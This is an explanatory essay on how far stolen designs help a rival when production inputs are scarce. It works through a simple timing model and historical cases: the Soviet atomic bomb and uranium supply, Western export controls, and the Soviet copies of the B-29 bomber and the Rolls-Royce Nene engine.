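# Stolen designs and production chokepoints in technology races

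## What a thief still needs after stealing a design

A state that steals the design of an atomic bomb still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium as the explosive material. By August 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence a fairly detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. Stolen software can work much sooner when the machines it needs are already standing. In 2011 the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel stole source code from AMSC, an American company whose software regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. Sinovel then copied a program compiled from that code into several turbines in Massachusetts, according to the U.S. Department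 of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*.

Governments and companies steal technology to save the time and money needed to develop it. How much they save depends on what they took and what they still have to find, buy or learn. An owner who has failed to keep a secret may still be able to withhold a material or machine the thief needs. American officials reasoned this way about uranium in the 1940s. The same reasoning is now relevant to computer chips and to the weights of AI models, which are the numbers set during training.

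### What thieves take and what they lack

A *design* is the information that defines a product, such as drawings, specifications or, for software, source code. A *process recipe* is the ordered steps and settings a factory uses to make the product. A turbine blade's design gives its shape and alloy, while its recipe gives the furnace temperatures and the order of the work. A firm can easily have one without the other. A *finished digital product* is a file that is ready to use, such as a compiled program. A thief can use it without manufacturing anything, given hardware to run it on. Source code is a borderline case because it is a design, but turning it into a working program takes little more than a compiler.

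The thief often still lacks a *production input*, meaning a material, machine, component or service needed to turn the design into a working product. Examples include enriched uranium and the machines that print patterns on chips. The thief may also lack *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people gain by doing a thing and never fully write down. Stolen documents can't supply all of this knowledge, but a rival can sometimes hire the people who have it.

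In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, tried to work out which of these mattered most. Chaired by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, it considered what the United States should stop Communist countries from acquiring. The task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. In all four, according to its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), the essence of the technology was "the detail of how to do things". Taking a finished product apart rarely revealed that detail.

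The task force also ranked 17 ways in which technology passes from one country to another. Turnkey factories, which the supplier builds and hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licences with extensive teaching. Engineering documents and technical data came seventh, and trade exhibits came last. The Board conceded that the ranking was arbitrary. Many of the people behind it also worked for companies that wanted to sell products abroad, so they had an interest in finding that product sales transferred little technology. Still, the order makes sense, because everything near the top requires a supplier who answers questions for years, and a thief doesn't have one.

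According to the Board, a country with a willing teacher still needed a clear, funded goal, competent people who would apply the technology themselves, and an industry able to provide parts, supplies, instruments and manufacturing equipment. The jet engine specialists thought the critical part of their technology was design and development, while the semiconductor specialists thought it was manufacturing. If both groups were right, stolen drawings would have been more useful to an engine maker than to a chip maker.

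### When an input becomes a chokepoint

A *chokepoint* is a production input that few suppliers control and that a rival cannot quickly replace. In *How are the US and China weaponising the global economy?* (Diggle and Bartholomew, 2025), Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, explains the idea by comparing T-shirts with rare earths, a group of industrial metals. A country could make 90% of the world's clothing and still have little leverage, because its customers could start a T-shirt industry within a few months. China's similar share of rare earth refining, about 90%, gives it more leverage because other countries would need many years to replace that supply.

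People now use "chokepoint" much more loosely. Axios' *It's one choke point after another in the global economy* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs analysts who apply it to strained data centre capacity and American power shortfalls, and a McKinsey definition under which "natural forces" may restrict the flow. A general power shortage holds up production but doesn't let any supplier refuse a particular rival, so it isn't a chokepoint in the narrower sense. The Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* likewise warns that not every constraint is a chokepoint. Its manufacturing examples of chokepoints include advanced semiconductor production in Taiwan.

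The Defense Science Board described a similar idea, which it called "keystone" equipment. This is the one specialised machine needed to complete a production line when all the other machines are general-purpose. A country may be able to buy everything else on the open market and still be unable to run the line. But keystone equipment is a chokepoint only if few firms make it, a condition the Board's definition did not include.

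### How much time a theft saves

A simple model helps here, and it is a simplification. Suppose that working out the design takes D years, that securing the input takes I years, and that a project can do both at once. Without theft, the project has to wait for the slower of the two, so it takes max(D, I) years. A thief who gets the complete design on the first day has only the input to wait for, and the project takes I years. The theft therefore saves:

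max(D, I) − I = max(D − I, 0)

Now take a design that needs four years of work, so that D = 4.

| Years to secure the input (I) | Project without theft | Project with theft | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the input takes five years, the thief saves no time, because an honest developer would have finished the design in four. If the input takes two years, the theft saves two years. The top row roughly describes a company that steals control software for turbines it has already built.

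Withholding an input delays a thief more than it delays a rival that does its own design work. Suppose a government can stretch I from two years to five by refusing to sell a machine. The rival then finishes in five years instead of four, while the thief finishes in five instead of two. The thief loses three years and the rival loses one, so in this example the theft no longer saves any time.

How much time theft saves depends on whether design work and production of the input can happen at the same time. Sometimes designers cannot finish until they have handled the material. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Soviet physicists had no plutonium samples to measure and learned of one troublesome property of the metal through espionage. If design work cannot begin until the input arrives, the total time is D + I, and theft saves all of D however long the input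 takes.

The model has two further limits. One is that stolen information can shorten production time (I) as well as design time (D). A stolen process recipe, for example, spares the thief some of the trial and error of production. In *Why spy?*, the historian Wellerstein (2015) holds that most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is making the explosive material. He adds that Soviet spies did pass on some information about those processes, although Soviet engineers had to figure out most of it themselves. So secrets that save design time are hard to separate from secrets that save production time, even in the case that seems to show the difference best.

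The model's other limit is that it treats an input as something a project either has or lacks, when the amount also matters. A project may have enough material for one unit years before it has enough for a hundred. A thief can therefore demonstrate a working unit while still producing far fewer than the original owner.

### Two measures and three questions

Two measures describe how far a missing input holds a thief back. *Delay to first unit* is the time between getting the design and making the first working product. *Scale gap* is the difference in how many units the thief and the original owner can make or run. The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb about four years after it got the description, but Holloway estimates that its stockpile was still only about a tenth of the American one around 1954. An observer who looked only at the test would have missed the lead the United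 States still had in stockpile size.

Mixing the two up has caused confusion. American forecasters of the late 1940s kept predicting a Soviet bomb in "five years", but the historian Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that most of them never specified what they meant by having a bomb, which could have been a working reactor, a first test or a sizable stockpile. Which measure matters most depends on the product. A single nuclear test changes how other states treat the country that carried it out, whereas a single jet engine or computer chip changes very little.

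Both measures are based on the assumption that a control only delays a rival's access to a technology. The Defense Science Board took the same view. It defined the aim of export controls as protecting American lead time, which it called extremely perishable because a country that is behind gains from its own efforts and from whatever leaks out of the countries ahead.

Whether an input holds a thief back at all comes down to three questions.

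A thief can sometimes do without a missing part, because engineers can design around it or accept a worse substitute. The product may be heavier or less reliable, so in these cases lacking the part hurts quality more than it delays production.

*Did anyone control it?* An indispensable input is no obstacle if a dozen firms in a dozen countries will sell it. One company or one government may control the supply, or several governments may have to agree to restrict it, in which case the restrictions are only as strong as the least willing government makes them.

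*How soon could the thief replace it?* The answer is the size of I, which can change over time, partly because of the control itself. In the introduction to their interview with Fishman, Diggle and Bartholomew warn that overusing chokepoints prompts rivals to build alternatives.

### Why the famous cases can mislead

Known thefts are a biased sample. They came to light because a prosecutor won a trial, a spy confessed or a government opened its archives. The record omits thefts that nobody noticed and most of those that led nowhere. Patterns in a few famous cases may therefore result more from how those cases became famous than from how theft works.

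A broader study suggests that a copier with the finished product in view usually still has most of the work to do. *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, by the economist Mansfield, describes a study of 48 new products that he and his colleagues chose more or less at random from major firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. They compared the time and money the innovator spent on each product with what a lawful imitator needed. On average the imitator needed about 70% of the time and 65% of the money, factory and equipment included. But for about half of the products, the imitator took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more than all of it. For roughly one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that appears in no patent. The figures are less reliable because 14 of the products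 had no imitator yet and the researchers relied on the innovating firm's estimates. The study also covered imitators in ordinary commerce, who had no stolen drawings and faced no embargo.

The closest thing to a full count of espionage comes from East Germany. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Meyersson and Glitz, 2017) covers all the information that East German informants supplied between 1970 and 1989, including the worthless reports. The published version (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A fairly small number of high-quality reports accounted for most of the gain. This is evidence against the claim that stolen information is always useless to a country with weak industry. It is less clear how far the finding applies to other countries.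 The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists East Germany's planned economy and the trade embargoes of the time among Glitz and Meyersson's own reservations.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compared imperial Germany's successful response to the British battleship Dreadnought with China's struggle to build fighters that rival American ones, and concluded that imitation no longer saves time or money. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) discussed the argument in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers*, published in the same journal within the year. Battleships and stealth fighters are among the most complex products of their periods, so the finding may not hold for simpler goods.

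Even with a bigger sample, nobody could observe what would have happened otherwise. A historian can see how many years a thief's project took but has to guess the model's D, because nobody ran the same project without the stolen design. Wellerstein considers the time that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project very hard to quantify, since Soviet scientists redid all of the work independently. A recent estimate in History Today's *Catching Fuchs* ranges from six months to two years. Export controls raise the same difficulty, since a country that takes ten years to build a machine under an embargo might have needed ten years without it, or might never have tried because it could have bought one.

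## Uranium and plutonium for the Soviet bomb, 1943–1951

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American atomic bomb, did not expect its scientific secrets to last. He thought Soviet physicists could work out the science within a few years, especially with German help, but he had doubts about Soviet industry. In September 1945 he estimated that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. His forecasts then grew longer. As Gordin recounts, Groves told the House of Representatives in October that another country would need 5 to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate that a Soviet project working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20, more likely 20.

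Several physicists gave shorter forecasts. Leo Szilard said six years, and in 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five. Many of the project's scientists had met leading Soviet physicists before the war and thought highly of them. But unlike most of these scientists, Groves knew how much of the world's uranium the United States and its allies had secured.

### An attempt to corner uranium

Before the war uranium was used mainly to make a yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had prospected for it and most people believed it was rare. To find out where it was, Groves had the staff of a secret survey, the Murray Hill Area Project, read tens of thousands of documents covering more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain formed the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy up the rights to uranium and to thorium, another metal that can be turned into bomb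 material. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how the Manhattan Project hid the spending from Congress by moving tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account. In 1945 Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their own supplies from the Soviet Union.

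Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, told the Secretary of War that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. That figure covered only the mines of 1945. Groves put the British Empire's share of the large, poorer deposits that companies could soon develop at 60% and Sweden's at 40%. Of the still poorer deposits that might come into use in ten years or more, regardless of cost, he said the Trust's group had only 35%, and Russia and Argentina had the rest.

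Groves knew that the Soviet Union had uranium, but he judged that its ore was far inferior and probably unusable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". In effect, he assumed that the Soviet government would care what uranium cost. He also told the Secretary that nobody could control all of the world's supply.

The Americans denied the Soviet Union material in Germany too. On Groves's orders, bombers attacked the plant that had made uranium metal for the German atomic project. American troops then removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area about to become part of the Soviet occupation zone. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Soviet intelligence noticed and understood what the Americans were trying to do.

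### What Fuchs delivered

Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had settled in Britain and joined its atomic research in 1941. He volunteered his help to the Soviet embassy in London and refused payment. From 1944 he worked in the theoretical department at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. There he learned the method of implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a piece of plutonium until a nuclear explosion begins. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book on the Soviet project, he passed on the key information about this method and a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions.

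*The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), by an economist who had worked in the Soviet system, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Shamberg quotes Yulii Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, who wrote that the description reached Soviet scientists in the second half of 1945. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, feared that it might be a fabrication meant to mislead them, so his colleagues checked it with many experiments and calculations. According to Shamberg, the material also had gaps, since the designers had data on the nuclear charge but no information on how to detonate it.

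Copying the bomb took much longer than the government had planned. In June 1946 it ordered the new design bureau, KB-11, to build experimental models by September 1947. In February 1948 it conceded that the main components were late because of unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties, and set a new deadline of March 1949. KB-11 had solved all the design problems by January 1949, more than three years after Fuchs's description arrived.

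### Where the uranium came from

In November 1942 the Soviet government decided to create a uranium industry, and prospecting in Central Asia began the next year. In April 1945 the mines had only 565 workers, including builders, and donkeys carried the ore down mountain paths in the Pamirs. Kurchatov needed about 50 tons of very pure uranium metal for an experimental reactor alone.

Kurchatov got uranium for the first Soviet reactor from Germany. In May 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton searched for the remains of the German atomic project and found about 100 tons of uranium compounds, some of which the Germans had taken from occupied Belgium. Khariton later said that, by Kurchatov's estimate, this find saved a year in building the reactor.

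A long-term supply came from the countries the Soviet army had occupied. Only in 1946 did the Soviets learn that there were very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains along the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Trust could buy the output of a mine in the Congo, but it had no way to keep the Soviet Union out of Saxony. Eastern Europe supplied 60 tons of uranium in ore in 1946, and Shamberg gives these figures for the years that followed:

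| Year | Uranium from Soviet Central Asia (tons) | Uranium from Eastern Europe (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 |

From 1947 to 1949, about four fifths of the uranium came from Eastern Europe. The Central Asian ore was very poor. In 1947 the mines' plants processed 176,600 tons of it to get 66 tons of uranium, less than 400 grams per ton of ore. The high-grade ore on which the United States had a near-monopoly was at least 50% uranium, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

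The Soviet government mined ore that an ordinary company would have left in the ground, and made up for its poor quality with labour. According to official figures cited by Holloway, more than 600,000 people worked on the atomic project in 1951, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. Some 200,000 of these were in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany. Prisoners did much of the construction. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, counts more than 20,000 of them at the plutonium site in the Urals in late 1947 and about 10,000 at KB-11.

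By 1948 the Soviet Union was mining enough uranium to work on an industrial scale, so the chokepoint lasted about three years after the war ended. Gordin lists the uranium shortage among the things that most slowed the Soviet project, along with run-down heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians.

### From uranium to plutonium

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it by exposing uranium to neutrons, and a chemical plant then separates it from the uranium and intensely radioactive waste. The Soviet Union had to build the facilities for every stage.

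The experimental reactor, F-1, held 45 tons of uranium and about 400 tons of graphite, which slows neutrons. Kurchatov started it in Moscow on 25 December 1946. It produced little plutonium, but it showed that the chain reaction worked and gave the engineers measurements for a much larger reactor. They had begun designing the larger reactor in March 1946 without waiting for the results.

The production reactor, known as "A", stood at a secret site in the southern Urals, where about 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, were at work in 1947 and 1948. It reached its full power of 100 megawatts on 22 June 1948. Breakdowns followed, and the operators had to shut it down for major repairs from January to late March 1949. (Holloway remembers the stoppage as lasting a year.)

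The separation plant next door started up at the end of 1948 and delivered its first product in February 1949. Shamberg reports that each ton of uranium yielded only 100 grams of plutonium, or 0.01%, and required more than 11 tons of nitric acid. A bomb needed roughly 5 kilograms of plutonium, so each one required about 50 tons of irradiated uranium, slightly more than the whole load of F-1.

In April 1949 Kurchatov received an 8.7-gram piece of plutonium metal. A third plant finished the bomb's two hemispheres at the beginning of August, and the Soviet Union exploded the bomb on a tower in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. By then the project had had the American description for about four years, but it had finished its own design, based on that description, only about seven months earlier. Plutonium arrived last, but the delay was shorter than the date of the theft suggests.

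The other bomb material, highly enriched uranium, took even longer. The Soviet plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of stages of fine filters to collect the lighter, explosive form. At first the plant could reach only 75% enrichment, short of the 94% the designers wanted. Engineers had to enrich the uranium further at a second plant with a 6,000-ton electromagnet, and according to Holloway the project had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. He thinks that if it had come sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have been a simpler kind that fires one piece of uranium into another. If so, the supply of material determined which American bomb the Soviets copied.

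KB-11 also had a better design of its own, which it began experiments on in the spring of 1948 but held back while it finished the copy. The Soviet Union tested this design on 24 September 1951. It weighed nearly half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful. By 1953, according to Shamberg, the Soviet Union had about 100 nuclear charges and the United States had 1,169.

### Calcium from Bitterfeld

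The United States tried to cut off the Soviet supply of pure calcium as well as ore. The Soviet plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, heated a uranium compound with calcium to turn it into metal. The calcium had to be exceptionally pure, because even a trace of boron in it would end up in the uranium, absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. Distilling the calcium removed such impurities.

In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told the Americans in Berlin that his plant had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt, one of the American intelligence officers on the case, tells the story in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. By January 1947 his section knew that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. American companies then made only 3 to 5 tons a year for purposes other than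 atomic energy, so there was little doubt that the Soviets wanted the calcium for their atomic program.

The Americans couldn't embargo the calcium itself, because the Soviets ran the plant, so they tried to cut off the plant's equipment. In mid-1947 informants reported that Bitterfeld was short of a heat-resistant steel for its containers and that a firm in the American zone was late delivering vacuum pumps. The US Army's European headquarters immediately stopped all shipments of both to the Soviet zone. Washington had already restricted exports of vacuum pumps in April 1946, which blocked an order from the Soviet trading organisation in New York.

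There is little sign that any of this held the bomb back. By mid-1949 the Soviets had stockpiled 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal. They also seem to have replaced Bitterfeld's most difficult step. The plant stopped distilling for about a year from July 1948, and Lowenhaupt believes this was because a distillation plant had started up in the Soviet Union. He calls the embargo's effect on the atomic programme, if any, "problematical", but he is sure that it made the Soviet bloc's industries manufacture a wider range of products.

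Export controls also had significant gaps. Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, identifies about $3 million worth of goods that Soviet buyers in New York obtained, apparently for the atomic programme, including machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste.

In the spring of 1948 a British intelligence officer, Eric Welsh, proposed that his agent at Bitterfeld sabotage the calcium used to make Soviet uranium by adding boron, which would ruin the uranium. A colleague at the CIA suggested boron enriched in the form that absorbs the most neutrons, which would do the same damage in amounts small enough that a routine chemical test might miss them. American officials gave the British the material without any paperwork. Then Bitterfeld stopped distilling the calcium. The agent would now have had to add much more boron to the raw calcium for enough to remain after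 a later distillation in the Soviet Union, and he refused because he thought he would be caught. No one had used the boron by the time of the Soviet test, and it went back into storage in the United States.

### Why the American estimates were wrong

American intelligence made its first estimate in October 1946, when the Office of Reports and Estimates, soon to be part of the CIA, predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next three years its analysts gathered more information, but their estimates became less accurate. In December 1947 they thought it almost certain that there would be no bomb before 1951 and doubted that there would be one before 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

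The earliest date was off by less than a year, but the most probable date, which readers were more likely to plan around, was off by almost four years.

Steury traces much of the error to uranium. The analysts had estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys, and the figures seemed scientifically sound. In June 1947 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons in the ground. But Shamberg's figures add up to almost 4,000 tons of uranium by the end of 1950, most of it from deposits outside the Soviet Union. The analysts also assumed that export controls were working and that equipment shortages were holding back the Soviet plants. They were confident that poor ore would offset any Soviet gains from German scientists or spying.

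The analysts could see that Bitterfeld was shipping enough calcium for two large plutonium reactors, but they concluded in the same June 1947 report that the Soviets could not have the uranium for a project of that size and that the programme must be going badly. Lowenhaupt, who helped reach that conclusion, later called it hubris. By mid-1949 the calcium implied up to 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate gave 850 tons as probable and 1,320 as possible. Shamberg's yearly totals come to about 1,500 tons by that date if deliveries in 1949 were spread evenly over the year. The calcium clearly gave the better estimate, though the match is partly luck, since some uranium is lost when ore is made into metal.

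German specialists helped more than the analysts acknowledged. By the end of 1948, about 300 German scientists and skilled workers were in the Soviet Union. Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the German project, helped set up production at Elektrostal and became a Hero of Socialist Labour after the test. The Soviets kept the Germans away from the design of the bomb, and those who visited the diffusion plant were too astonished by its scale to help. The Germans helped most with making pure uranium metal, for which the Soviet Union had no existing industry.

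The analysts also used the American project as their timetable, although the Soviets knew from the start that a bomb would work. Above all, the analysts, like Groves, asked what a poor and devastated country could reasonably afford. Gordin argues that all the forecasters left out Stalin, who could divert resources from the civilian economy, take factories from Eastern Europe and send prisoners to build the plants. Even so, the Soviet project missed its leaders' first target date of 1947.

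### How much time the espionage saved

After the Soviet Union collapsed, some retired intelligence officers claimed that spies deserved the real credit for the Soviet bomb. In 1992, Khariton responded by admitting that the first bomb was a copy of the American one, but he insisted that the stolen papers could have produced nothing by themselves. Both sides had reputations to protect, and many of the scientists had learned only then that they had been following an American design.

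According to Shamberg, several Russian publications say that the American design saved the Soviet Union a year. Carnegie Quarterly reports that without intelligence about the American bomb, the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did.

The dates of the two Soviet designs allow a rough check on how much time espionage saved. If it shortened only the design work, plutonium would still have been ready in August 1949, but the Soviets would have had to wait for their own design, which they tested two years later. Two years probably overstates the saving, because KB-11 had slowed work on that design to finish the copy. The saving is also unlikely to have been zero, since KB-11 needed until January 1949 even with the American description to follow. A saving of about a year fits these dates well. Khariton also valued the copy because the Americans had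 already shown that it worked, and he thought it would have been irresponsible to risk the first test on anything else.

But the spies also supplied information about production, as Wellerstein noted. In July 1943 Kurchatov wrote that he had studied 237 intelligence reports from the United States. Ten dealt with developing a uranium bomb. More than two thirds dealt with producing the material for a bomb: reactors, uranium chemistry, making pure metal, and enrichment methods, including the centrifuge. Kurchatov told a government minister that such intelligence let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. Khariton, who had no wish to overstate the spies' role, agreed that they had contributed to the foundations of the Soviet atomic industry.

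It is harder to say how much production time this saved. Knowing that a method works spares a project some dead ends, although Holloway points out that the Soviets, like the Americans, pursued every route to a bomb anyway. The Soviets also still had to build the plants. For gaseous diffusion, they had 29 of the reports on Kurchatov's list and the official American history of the project, which the US government had published in 1945. They still had to hold a competition among nine institutions to develop the filters, and they did not get usable uranium until 1951.

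The two estimates may also measure different things. The one-year figure covers only the American design, while the estimate of 1951 or 1952 seems to cover everything the spies supplied, including any information that saved time in making plutonium.

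## Soviet copies of the B-29 and the Rolls-Royce Nene, 1944–1953

The Soviet Union got an aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb by copying the American B-29, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima. In the same years it copied a British jet engine, the Rolls-Royce Nene, for its MiG-15 fighter. In both cases, Soviet engineers had complete examples that they could measure, run and cut up. These gave them nearly everything they needed to make the copies, so they did not depend on stolen drawings.

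### Taking a B-29 apart

During the war the Soviet government asked for 120 B-29s, and the United States sent none. On 29 July 1944 a B-29 damaged in a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok. Two more landed there later and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews. It later secretly let them leave through Iran but kept the aircraft.

The designer Andrei Tupolev was already working on the "64", a Soviet bomber with characteristics similar to the B-29's. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government dropped it in June 1945 in favour of an exact copy of the B-29. Stalin allowed two years for the work. *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) describes how Tupolev's bureau took one B-29 apart, kept a second on the ground for reference, flew a third to gather data and train crews, and scavenged parts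 from a wrecked one. The engineers weighed, measured and photographed every part, identified its material, and assigned it to a factory, which had to reproduce it exactly.

CBS News' *Piece By Piece* reports that Smithsonian Institution researchers counted about 105,000 parts, 40,000 detailed drawings, and 900 factories and research institutes in the Soviet effort to copy the B-29. People worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. Some suppliers wanted to use their own products or methods, but Tupolev insisted that they copy the Boeing sample. He had been a prisoner until 1941, and he knew that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, might treat any change as treason.

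Even so, an exact copy was impossible. American mills rolled aluminium sheet to fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills used millimetres and could not convert. A skin 1/16 of an inch thick measures 1.59 millimetres, so the engineers had to use a Soviet sheet that was slightly thicker or thinner. Always choosing the thicker sheet would have made the bomber too heavy, and always choosing the thinner one would have made parts of it too weak, so they first worked out how much strength each aluminium part needed. *Tupolev Tu-4*, on the commercial aviation site MiGFlug, gives a range of 0.8 to 1.8 millimetres for the skin of the copy and an excess weight of 340 kilograms. The site is a weak source, but the weight fits the magazine's statement that the Tu-4 came within 1% of its target.

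The engineers used a Soviet engine, the 2,300-horsepower ASh-73TK, instead of copying the American one. Soviet factories had built engines under licence from the American engine's maker, Wright, for years. The engineers also fitted Soviet cannon and radios, but they had no Soviet substitute for the system that aimed the guns. The B-29's pressurised crew cabin could not have large openings for guns, so analogue computers from General Electric aimed them by remote control. Soviet industry had to learn to make many of the parts for the first time.

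The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, not quite two years after Stalin's order and almost three years after the first B-29 landed. Twenty aircraft went through a test programme, and the air force began to use the bomber in 1949. By 1950 the air force had more than 270, and Soviet factories eventually built about 850. On 18 October 1951 a Tu-4 made the first Soviet air drop of an atomic bomb.

### Britain sells the Nene

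In the spring of 1946 the Soviet government asked Britain for Rolls-Royce Nene engines, the smaller Derwent, and the rights to manufacture both. According to Sukhanovsky's *Klimov* (2012), when officials told Stalin of the plan, he asked what kind of fool would sell his secrets. The book is an authorised biography of Vladimir Klimov, the designer in charge of copying the engines, and gives him a great deal of credit.

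Britain sold jet engines to the Soviet Union but refused to sell the right to manufacture them. The fullest British account is a ministerial speech in Hansard (1953), the official record of Parliament. In July 1946 the government classified the manufacturing rights for all jet engines as secret. For some months it also withheld export licences for the engines, but it gave way in the autumn after Soviet pressure. Stafford Cripps, the minister for trade, wanted the exports, and the prime minister, Clement Attlee, thought a refusal would only cause suspicion. A junior minister later explained in Hansard (1948) that the Nene was on the "Open" list and that refusing a licence would have gone against general export policy. Rolls-Royce delivered 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents between December 1946 and January 1948. The government banned further sales in March 1948.

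Accounts differ on whether any documents went with the engines. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* says the Soviet Union received technical documentation. Sukhanovsky writes that the Russians got none, though he sometimes calls the Soviet copies licensed. Hansard, the best evidence of what Britain approved, records approval for engines only. But the buyers also toured the Rolls-Royce works, where their hosts showed Klimov and the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan drawings and some of the machining. A member of Klimov's bureau studied how Rolls-Royce made the main components.

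Because Britain sold the engines, Soviet engineers had as much access to the Nene's design as a thief could have hoped for. A spy might have brought out some drawings or a few parts, but they had 25 working Nenes and could use up six of them in measurements, materials analysis and long test runs. Before it had a Nene to study, Klimov's bureau began designing a larger engine on the same pattern in mid-1946, working from a few magazine articles and one photograph of a cross-section. Its designers revised the project once they had measured an actual Nene.

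### Heat, stress and creep

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. The combustor and the turbine make up the *hot section*. The turbine blades face the harshest conditions there, because they sit in the hot gas while their fast rotation pulls them outward from the wheel. Sukhanovsky gives a temperature above 700°C and a pull of more than 2.5 tonnes on each square centimetre of metal.

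Under such conditions metal *creeps*, or stretches slowly and permanently, under a load it could easily bear for a few minutes. The gap between the blade tips and the casing has to be small because gas that leaks through it does no work. Mechanics therefore have to replace the engine before the blades stretch far enough to hit the casing. A blade alloy has to resist creep for many hours without cracking or corroding in the hot gas.

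Klimov's bureau had met the problem in 1945, when it copied a German jet engine, the Junkers Jumo 004. The drawings took less than a month. Germany had been short of nickel and chromium during the war, so Junkers had used steels that gave the blades too little margin. Junkers later made the blades hollow and blew cooling air through them. On Soviet test stands the engines ran well for about 50 hours, and only a few lasted 100. Because the German designers had lacked metals rather than knowledge, even a perfect copy of their engine would have worn out just as quickly.

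Rolls-Royce made the Nene's turbine blades from Nimonic 80, a British alloy of nickel and chromium. Small additions of titanium and aluminium form fine particles in the metal that hinder creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. Chemical analysis of a blade can identify the alloy's ingredients, but it doesn't fully show how the maker melted, shaped and heat-treated the metal. Stepan Mikoyan, a test pilot and nephew of Artem Mikoyan, trained for a time at a factory that made the Soviet Nene. People there told him that the blade alloy had been the hardest thing to copy, and that the secret workshops in England were those that made the alloy and machined the blades.

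The first Soviet substitute, KhN80T, matched Nimonic 80 in strength at high temperature but not in resistance to creep. As a result, the blades of the RD-500, the Soviet copy of the Derwent, lengthened dangerously. Another 30% of the blades failed inspection because the crystals in the metal had re-formed during manufacture. The RD-500 passed a 100-hour acceptance test in September 1948, but no engine in service came close to 100 hours.

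Soviet metallurgists caught up over several years by developing better alloys of their own, with British blades for comparison. VIAM, the Soviet institute for aviation materials, describes one of these alloys, EI437B, as the best forged blade alloy of its time. It belongs to the same family as Nimonic 80. By 1952 the makers guaranteed the main Soviet engine derived from the Nene for 250 hours.

A popular story is that the Soviets identified the Nene's alloys from metal shavings taken from Rolls-Royce. In one version, Klimov dropped handkerchiefs on the factory floor and picked up the shavings with them. Sukhanovsky retells this but dismisses it as baseless factory folklore. In another version, the visitors carried out shavings stuck to their shoes, or even a blade. A contributor to *WI - Cripps doesn't agree to provide Nene engines*, a thread on an alternative-history forum, mentions this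 version in passing and gives no evidence. Even if the story were true, it would explain very little, because Soviet chemists soon had whole blades to analyse, and shavings would not have shown them the heat treatment either.

### From the RD-45 to Korea

The first engines reached Plant 45, a Moscow factory, at the end of 1946. Engineers from several factories measured and drew the Nene in two months. When they asked to improve a few things, Klimov told them to change nothing until they had gained experience. The engineers could easily convert inches to millimetres, but they also had to decide how tightly the parts should fit. Too loose a fit reduced the engine's performance, and too tight a fit made parts fail.

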